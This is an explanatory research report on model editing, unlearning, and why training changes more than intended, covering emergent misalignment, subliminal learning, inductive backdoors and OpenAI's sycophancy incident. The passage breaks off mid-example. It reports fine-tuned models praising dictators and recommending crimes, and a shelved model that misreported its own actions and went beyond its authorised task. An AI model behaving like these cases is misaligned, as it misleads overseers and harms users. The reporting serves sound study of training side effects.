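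Two features of the usual tests account for most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only whether it predicts the next word. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. The other is that the tester cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. When ROME-edited Llama-3-8b wrote its own answers without further instructions, a second model judged 95.4% of them correct if they were cut off at that length, but 47.8% if they continued until Llama ended them. The longer answers often repeated the name or added something false. In these cases, the edit stored the new fact but damaged how the model answers.

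After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate in realistic tests was about 10%, and for ROME and MEMIT it was below 1%.

### Why edits in sequence do more damage

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that sequential edits made models forget neighbouring facts, gradually at first and then abruptly. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the difference between sequential and batch editing to the growth of the weights. The upper limit on this growth rises linearly with the number of edits if each edit ignores the previous ones, but only logarithmically if each edit protects the keys of earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit (2025).

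Their own method keeps a running total of all keys and corrects each new edit so that the weights always equal those from a single batch calculation. Its limit stays constant, while the logarithmic limit is about ten times as high after 10,000 edits. The proof assumes that keys and errors stay below a fixed size, but both can grow with the weights, so the assumption is least reliable when a model is close to collapse. The weights match those from batch editing exactly only if the edits to different layers are independent and we ignore rounding.

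After 10,000 CounterFact edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of them. Its score on a test of general knowledge was 70.5%, down only slightly from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer for only 49.0% of rephrased prompts, and its score for leaving unrelated prompts unchanged was 8.8%. That last score was already as low as 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so later edits did little further harm.

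*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) instead uses a form of fine-tuning called GLIME. At each edit, GLIME trains the model on the new fact, a few earlier edits, and pairs of better and worse answers to ordinary requests. It also keeps each weight change at right angles to the main directions of earlier changes. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had to write its own answers after all of a benchmark's edits had been made.

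| Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Unrelated facts | Questions that use the new fact as one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 18.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 20.9% | 7.9% |
| MEMIT | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights | 3.5% | 4.6% | 71.4% | 6.0% |

AlphaEdit scored 60.4%, but would have scored 91.2% with teacher forcing. GRACE leaves the original weights intact, so the unedited model may score close to GRACE's 71.4% on unrelated facts. If so, editing with GLIME lost almost half of the model's knowledge of those facts. GLIME is a large improvement on the methods of 2022, but the model gave the right answer less than one time in five when it had to reason from an edited fact.

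ROME and its successors have particular difficulty with several edits to the same subject, because the edits share a key and a matrix returns only one value for each key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method designed for this case. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 sequential edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Suppressing an answer and deleting knowledge

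Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model, for instance because it is private or dangerous. *Position* (2026) says unlearning should leave the model as it would have been if it had never been trained on the data. Because training is partly random, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls unlearning exact when the altered model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without that data.

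Making an answer less likely does not meet this standard. Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn one newspaper article about a fire. A model retrained without it might still know about the fire from other articles, so a model that has learned never to mention the fire withholds too much. It might also still reveal a detail that appeared only in that article if a user asks in an unexpected way. For a dangerous skill, there may be no list of the documents that taught it, so even the standard is unclear.

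*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, meaning the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts but the knowledge may remain in its weights. More direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the features for an image class the network was supposed to have forgotten, then steered the network with them. For most of the 12 unlearning methods tested, this largely restored the network's ability to recognise the class. The result might not carry over to language models, but it shows that testing only a network's outputs can miss knowledge that remains in it.

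Tests of language models also find that attempts to remove knowledge can remove too little or too much. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, point out that existing benchmarks miss both knowledge that resurfaces when someone rephrases a question and damage to unrelated knowledge. Such damage is harder to measure because it could affect anything the model knows beyond the listed facts to forget. Removed knowledge can also return after further training.

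### Finding everything that depends on a fact

To edit or delete a fact exactly, a developer would have to know beforehand which other answers depend on it. Some of these dependencies are logical. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses rules to list facts that must change, such as the First Lady, and others that must stay the same, such as the capital and the currency, when an edit replaces Biden with Trump as US president. But people have to write such rules for each kind of relation, and the lists grow quickly. If every person or place has 20 recorded links to others, there are up to 400 facts two steps away and 8,000 three steps away. Cohen and colleagues included only facts up to two steps away.

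Other dependencies exist only because facts share weights, so logic alone would not reveal them. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) looks for these by comparing the activations that two facts produce. The more similar the activations are, the more likely an edit to one fact is to disturb the other, even if the facts seem unrelated. The method needs only a partial run of the model for each fact, which is little enough compute to map many facts. Like the cosine check for steering vectors, the score cannot show which fact depends on the other. Direction matters because an edit that changes the president should also change the First Lady, but an edit that changes the First Lady need not change the president, who may have remarried. Developers lack a measure that covers both kinds of dependence, gives their direction, and predicts how much each answer will change.

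## Why does training change more than its designers intended?

When developers edit a fact with ROME or MEMIT, they choose which weights to change and calculate the change. In training, they supply only examples or rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Many settings of the weights usually fit the examples equally well, but the resulting networks can behave very differently on inputs the examples did not cover.

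### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a tiny model to judge whether statements are true. The input x₁ is 1 if an encyclopedia supports the statement and −1 if the encyclopedia contradicts it. The input x₂ is 1 if the user believes the statement and −1 if the user doubts it. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In every training example the user happens to be right, so the inputs are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

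With the weights (1, 0), the output matches the encyclopedia, and with (0, 1), it matches what the user believes. Both pairs get every training example right, as does any other pair that adds up to 1. But when the user believes something false, the inputs are (−1, 1), so the first pair gives −1 and the second gives 1.

Because the two inputs are always equal in training, the algorithm changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. The starting weights therefore decide which rule the model ends up closer to.

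| Starting weights | Weights after training | Error on the training data | Output when the user believes something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | −0.6 ("false") |
| (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 ("true") |

Several rules fit the data, so the data alone do not determine which one the model learns. This problem is called underdetermination, and ten thousand more examples of the same kind would not fix it. A single example with a mistaken user would, because only (1, 0) fits that example as well. But to choose that example, the developer has to know which rules fit the existing data, and a language model can learn rules that nobody has thought of.

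Training also changes the answers to inputs outside the training data, because the same weights produce them. In the second row of the table, the output for (1, 0), a true statement on which the user has no opinion, rises from 0 to 0.2. More generally, let g(A) be the vector of how strongly each weight affects the score for answer A. A training step of size η that raises this score changes the score for another answer B by about η × g(A) · g(B), which is zero only if the two vectors are at right angles.

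In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied the direction that makes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, relative to harmless ones. Nadaf measured how closely the first training step on several datasets aligned with that direction. A random step had a cosine similarity of about 0.000003. Steps on real text had similarities of about 0.02, with harmless chat (0.023) slightly higher than code with security holes (0.019). This overlap is small, but it could add up over many training steps.

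### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that training a model on one task can cause unintended changes in its behaviour on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests and answers whose code contained security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

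The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In the study's control conditions, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The insecure code was nearly the same with or without that framing, so the model must have picked up something about why someone would write it. Code with hidden flaws fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the person who asks", but the second rule no longer fits when a teacher has requested the flaws.

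Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, whereas correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

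Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning. Of these, the feature with the most control over misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious one. The model then becomes more likely to give bad advice, as it was trained to do, but also to behave badly in other situations.

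*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and the web pages that matched these features often told stories about villains. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so this test does not show whether training can teach that behaviour without causing the broader misalignment.

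Training data can also lead a model to act like a harmful character even when nothing in the data is harmful. Qureshi's post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues added 90 innocuous biographical facts to a model's training data (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, December 2025). Each fact could apply to many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to answer as he might. A filter that checks training examples one at a time would find nothing to remove.

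### Which models become misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they compared how a version trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

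The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion) showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of the two runs, which differed only in their random seed. Larger models tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of 0.67). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that alignment fell in four large models after training on insecure code.

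Training on other data can also misalign smaller models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports tips misaligned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Wang and colleagues report that models in that work with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

One of the original controls also failed in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse. The code's stated purpose may therefore matter only in some models, and a developer cannot tell from the training data alone whether a given model will become misaligned.

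### A preference that passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that have no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
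2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when both models had the same starting weights, but not when their starting weights differed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory behind this condition, which is that when a student imitates a teacher with the same starting weights, its weights move in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

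A short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher and student started from the same weights, and acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by d. On some unrelated input, let g list how strongly each weight affects the output. The teacher's output then exceeds the student's by about g · d, and a training step that narrows the gap moves the student's weights by η(g · d)g, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and d is η(g · d)², which is never negative, so on any input the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. If the student had started from different weights, its g would be different, and the overlap would no longer be a square and could be negative.

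This does not guarantee that every trait transfers. Suppose d = (1, 2), g = (3, −1) and η = 0.1. The gap is 1 and the student moves by (0.3, −0.1). The dot product of this step with d is positive, at 0.1, but if the love of cats increases with the second weight alone, that trait weakens slightly in the student.

Tang and colleagues tested whether shared starting weights are necessary, using two families of small open models and many training settings. They counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The Pythia models in the table differ in the order of their original training data, while the OLMo models differ in the data itself.

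| What teacher and student share | Pythia: runs above every control | Pythia: median gain in those runs | OLMo: runs above every control | OLMo: median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Original data or their order only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
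| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Even in the last row, far more runs succeeded than chance would produce. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared starting weights, though it is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model. Sharing only the starting weights still helped noticeably with Pythia but not with OLMo.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

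*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation of subliminal learning when the teacher gets its trait from a prompt. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the teacher's numbers. When the researchers reversed the student's shift along that vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. For four animals, steering with the teacher's vector had no effect, and students did not acquire a preference for those animals.

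Subliminal learning also depends on the details of the training and test setup. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud...") in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When they left that prompt out of the test, the rate was 12.9%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and none in Qwen when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the use of LoRA cannot fully explain when transfer occurs.

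### Side effects in ChatGPT

Ordinary product training has had unintended effects too, not just laboratory experiments that use deliberately odd data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that OpenAI's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

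OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was good or that it was pleasing, much as the tiny model's data fitted two rules. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests and users in a small trial liked it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

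A harmless case shows more precisely how a behaviour spreads. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. The reward used to train the personality had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

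OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers to fine-tune later models, which reinforced the tendency. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

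OpenAI caught a more serious problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, before releasing it. On 28 September 2026, the company said that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Training a model to persist could also teach it to ignore limits, since both help it finish tasks, but OpenAI has not published an analysis that traces the behaviour to a particular reward.

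### Training usually reaches its target

Even so, the effects of training are not random. The models in the insecure-code experiments learned to write insecure code, and mostly did so before other problems appeared. In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the skill on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. The side effect is therefore at least partly separable from the intended skill, which matters for attempts to correct training while it runs.

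Good data also had the intended effect in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments. Training on correct advice did not make models misaligned, and about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. However, GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few training steps on some harmless text written by people.

Developers also succeed with broad targets. OpenAI says that new safety training made GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor of the shelved model, significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the claim rests on internal and external attempts to jailbreak the model. Even the sycophantic update did well on one of its targets. It included a reward for users' approval, and the users who tried it before release liked it.

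## Can the effects of training data be predicted before training?

OpenAI found out about ChatGPT's goblins and sycophancy only after it had trained the models. To forecast such changes, a developer would have to use the dataset and the base model (the model before the new training) to predict which behaviours will become more or less frequent, and by how much. This is the second test of exactness applied to training.

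The simplest approach is to read the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model only the dataset and asks it to list the most likely effects of fine-tuning. But reading reveals little when the data look harmless, as in subliminal learning, where sequences of numbers can pass on a love of cats. Three other methods use what the model computes when it processes the data.

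### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Training the model again without that example would give the answer directly, but would take a separate training run for each example. Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from statistics to neural networks in 2017. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, slightly simplified, it is

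change in loss on q after removing z ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here q is a test text, z is a training example and n is the number of training examples. The loss is a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse, and the gradient g(z) lists how strongly each weight affects the loss on z. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Removing an example shifts the weights further in directions where the loss is flat, and H⁻¹ accounts for this.

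Suppose a model has a single weight w and always predicts w. Its 100 training examples are fifty 1s and fifty 9s, and the loss on an example y is ½(w − y)². Training sets w to the average, 5, and H is 1. If the test example is 10, g(q) is −5, and for a training example of 9, g(z) is −4. The formula predicts that removing one 9 will raise the test loss by 20/100 = 0.20, and retraining without it raises the loss by 0.203. But if we remove all fifty 9s, the estimates add up to 10, while the true increase is 28. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that both the classical method and its Bayesian variant add up the effects of individual examples. The total can be a poor approximation for a whole dataset even when the estimate for one example is good.

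For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, too many to compute in full. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations, all of which also compress the gradients. GradSim leaves H out and measures how similar the gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from how the gradients vary together across the data. K-FAC replaces each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion numbers to two million. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), other methods follow training step by step, or retrain models on random parts of the data.

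The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard corrections for stopping early alter what the formula estimates.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

Researchers usually test influence estimates with the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. They retrain the model on many random subsets of its data, add up the influence estimates for each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the real outcomes. For GPT-2, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text. A high score means that the estimates rank the subsets correctly, but they may still get the size of the effects wrong.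 In large language models, the estimates may not match the real effects well at all. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full set of texts and one on the same texts without a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For each test sentence that only the model trained on the full set handled correctly, they looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences.

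For the pattern "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of these ten sentences contained the pattern with the largest grammar model and the best of the three approximations. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. Many of the sentences without the pattern were still relevant, such as ones like "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, the share was at most 35%. When a model trained on Wikipedia had learned that Paris is the capital of France, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names.

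Removing the data for a fact often had little effect. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both names and, for rarer names, every sentence that mentioned either. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. It may have guessed some of the facts it still got right from what it knew about similar cases. The researchers trained each model only once, although influence estimates can vary considerably between training runs.

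A more basic limitation for forecasting is that influence functions use the weights of a model that has already been trained. A developer could calculate the gradients from the base model's weights instead, but without H this reduces to the earlier formula for a single training step, which becomes less reliable as the weights change. The developer also has to specify the behaviour beforehand, and *Concept Influence* (2026) requires it as a differentiable function of the weights, such as the loss on a set of sample answers. The scores then rank the training examples, but some example will always rank first, even if the dataset as a whole makes the behaviour less frequent.

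### Injecting the average of a dataset

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use activations to forecast the effects of training data without training a copy of the model. They call this task Data2Behavior, and their method has four steps.

1. Run the base model on the training examples and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. Average the activations in each layer over all examples.
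3. Ask the base model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?". While it answers, add the averages, multiplied by a coefficient α, to its activations.
4. Count the answers that show the behaviour.

This is activation steering with the dataset's average as the steering vector, except that the researchers do not subtract a contrasting set's average. They tested it on datasets designed to pass on a preference by subliminal learning. People and language models had screened these datasets for visible connections with the preferred thing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred thing.

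| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were off by less than five points. For Reagan, the method forecast a rise of 13 points, but the actual rise was 89. For New York, it forecast a rise, but the preference almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data reduced it further, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o found any sign of the four preferences.

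The method also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on each of four harmless-looking or code datasets. It correctly forecast that this rate would rise from 40.8% in every case. But the two datasets with the highest forecasts, 52.1% and 47.3%, produced the smallest increases, to 44.9% and 41.9%, so a developer who chose the dataset with the lowest forecast would have picked one of the two that raised the rate most.

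The forecast also depends on α. With the average of eight Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.4% for α = 1, 21.0% for α = 2 and 2.4% for α = 3, where the model began to write nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and used the best result as the forecast. A developer cannot tell which result is best before training, because there is no real outcome to compare them with. The model's failure at high values also limits how large a change the method can forecast, which may be why it missed most of the rise for Reagan.

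Wang and colleagues report that forecasting takes about 20% as much processor time as fine-tuning, with measurements ranging from 10% to 27%. For pandas on Qwen3-14B, the forecast took about 7 minutes and the fine-tuning 42. The time saved would matter for larger runs, but at this scale a developer could simply train the model and measure the result. As few as four examples were enough to forecast the right direction for Reagan. However, every example in that dataset carried the preference, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder. The developer also has to know what to ask, and reading lists of numbers would not suggest a question about Reagan.

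### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Goodfire, an interpretability company, designed its method to find changes that nobody has thought to test for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data, which gives a preferred answer and a rejected one for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these pairs to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

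The method rests on a known result about training with a reward. Suppose training maximises a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The ideal trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability. If β is 1 and answers with emoji get one extra point, their odds rise by a factor of 2.7. If 10% of the base model's answers contained emoji, about 23% will do so after training. Anything that is more common in preferred answers can become more common in the model's own answers, whether or not the people who made the dataset wanted it.

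To find such differences, Bhalla and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model as it is before DPO, and group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups.
2. Sort the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, without regard to which answer is the preferred one.
3. For each pair, score a feature +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over each group of features.
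4. Compare the average for each kind of pair with the average for all other pairs. This removes differences that run through the whole dataset, for instance because preferred answers are longer.
5. Keep the differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and rank them by size.

For example, if three of a group's four features are active only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, the group's score for that pair is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the group's average score is 0.3 for pairs about medicine and 0.1 for other pairs, the difference is 0.2. The method predicts that DPO will make these features more active in the model's answers about medicine.

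The researchers tested this on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 made for its open Olmo models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on this data with DPO, had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after training, and measured how the features had changed. The forecasts had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes. A second version of the method starts from a particular kind of prompt and predicts what the data will teach the model to do there. Its R² was 0.58, partly because many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data.

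An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures how well the method predicts changes in the features of a sparse autoencoder, so it does not mean that the method predicts behaviour rates to within 10%. Someone still has to interpret each group of features and find out how often the matching behaviour occurs. Like the correlations reported for steering, the R² also sets no bound on the error. The test prompts came from the training dataset, so it is unclear how well the forecasts hold for other inputs.

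### What the forecasts turned up

Nobody had to name a behaviour in advance, and some findings were unexpected. The analysis showed that parts of Dolci reward unsafe answers, often when the user presents the request as fiction. Standard tests confirmed that models, including Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a group of examples that reward stories in which people pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

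In another case, the model began to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, even though general tests showed almost no change in sycophancy.

Preventing these behaviours was harder than forecasting them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four that appeared only with certain prompts, but only one, inventing web links on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically clear amount. After they removed examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training. The effect of a dataset therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, which a forecast based only on the new data can miss.

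Goodfire is adding the method to Silico, its platform for model developers, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Ai2 (2026) describes Goodfire's experiments approvingly but reports no tests of its own. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the 0.9 figure.

Another group independently found that DPO made Olmo-3-7B less safe. They tried to forecast how post-training would change a model's ranking of 265 values, such as intellectual property rights or luxury. They represented each value as a direction in the activations and measured how far the dataset's average pointed along it. The forecast rankings were mostly better than chance, though much of this success may come from one factor, whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. The method does not forecast the size of any change.

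One of its failures also suggests a weakness in Goodfire's approach. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that Olmo would become safer. Olmo became less safe, which the researchers explain by noting that even the preferred answers were much less safe than Olmo's own would have been. Comparing only the preferred and rejected answers leaves out how safe the model's own answers are.

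### When the model generates its own data

None of these methods has yet been shown to predict the effects of reinforcement learning in which the model is trained on its own answers. Goodfire writes that it can predict what "RL will amplify or suppress", but its experiments use DPO on a fixed dataset. The company's list of future work includes reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and training on data collected as the model runs.

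In reinforcement learning, the developer has no complete dataset to analyse before training, because the model's answers change during training. The formula with exp(r/β) suggests a way to forecast the result anyway, since it needs only the base model and the reward. A developer could sample answers from the base model, score them, and weight each one by exp(r/β). The weighted share of answers that show a behaviour would then be the forecast of how often a model trained to the optimum shows it.

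The effects of reinforcement learning are hard to predict from samples of the base model because training can make very rare behaviours common. Suppose the base model cheats on a task in one answer out of a million, and the reward for cheating is high enough to multiply its odds by a million. A perfectly optimised model would cheat about half the time, but a sample of 10,000 answers from the base model would have a 99% chance of containing no cheating.

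## Can training be corrected while it runs?

Forecasts made from the base model can miss behaviour that becomes common only as training proceeds. A developer could instead measure what the model is learning during training and correct it. Control engineers call relying on a forecast open-loop control, and correcting from measurements closed-loop control. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour whatever the temperature. Adding a thermostat makes it closed-loop, since the thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heater on or off, so nobody has to calculate beforehand how much heat the room will lose.

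In February 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argued in his essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that developers mostly train models in open loop. They choose the data and rewards, train the model, test it, and adjust the set-up for the next run. Each training step corrects only the error on the task, and nothing in the loop measures whether the model is also becoming more sycophantic. McGrath wants interpretability tools to show what each example would teach the model, so that the developer can accept some of it and refuse the rest. He calls this intentional design.

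### Arithmetic in pirate speech

McGrath's example is a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, he compares the gradient in the residual stream with each feature of a sparse autoencoder, giving more weight to features that are active in the text. This produces a list of what the update would strengthen, which includes arithmetic, pirate speech, encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

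A developer who wants only the arithmetic might delete the pirate directions from every update. McGrath writes that this fails because the model finds a new way to express the concept. A small example shows how. Suppose a model has two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output is their sum. The input m carries the arithmetic, and the input s, which is 1 or −1, carries the style:

h₁ = a × s

h₂ = m + b × s

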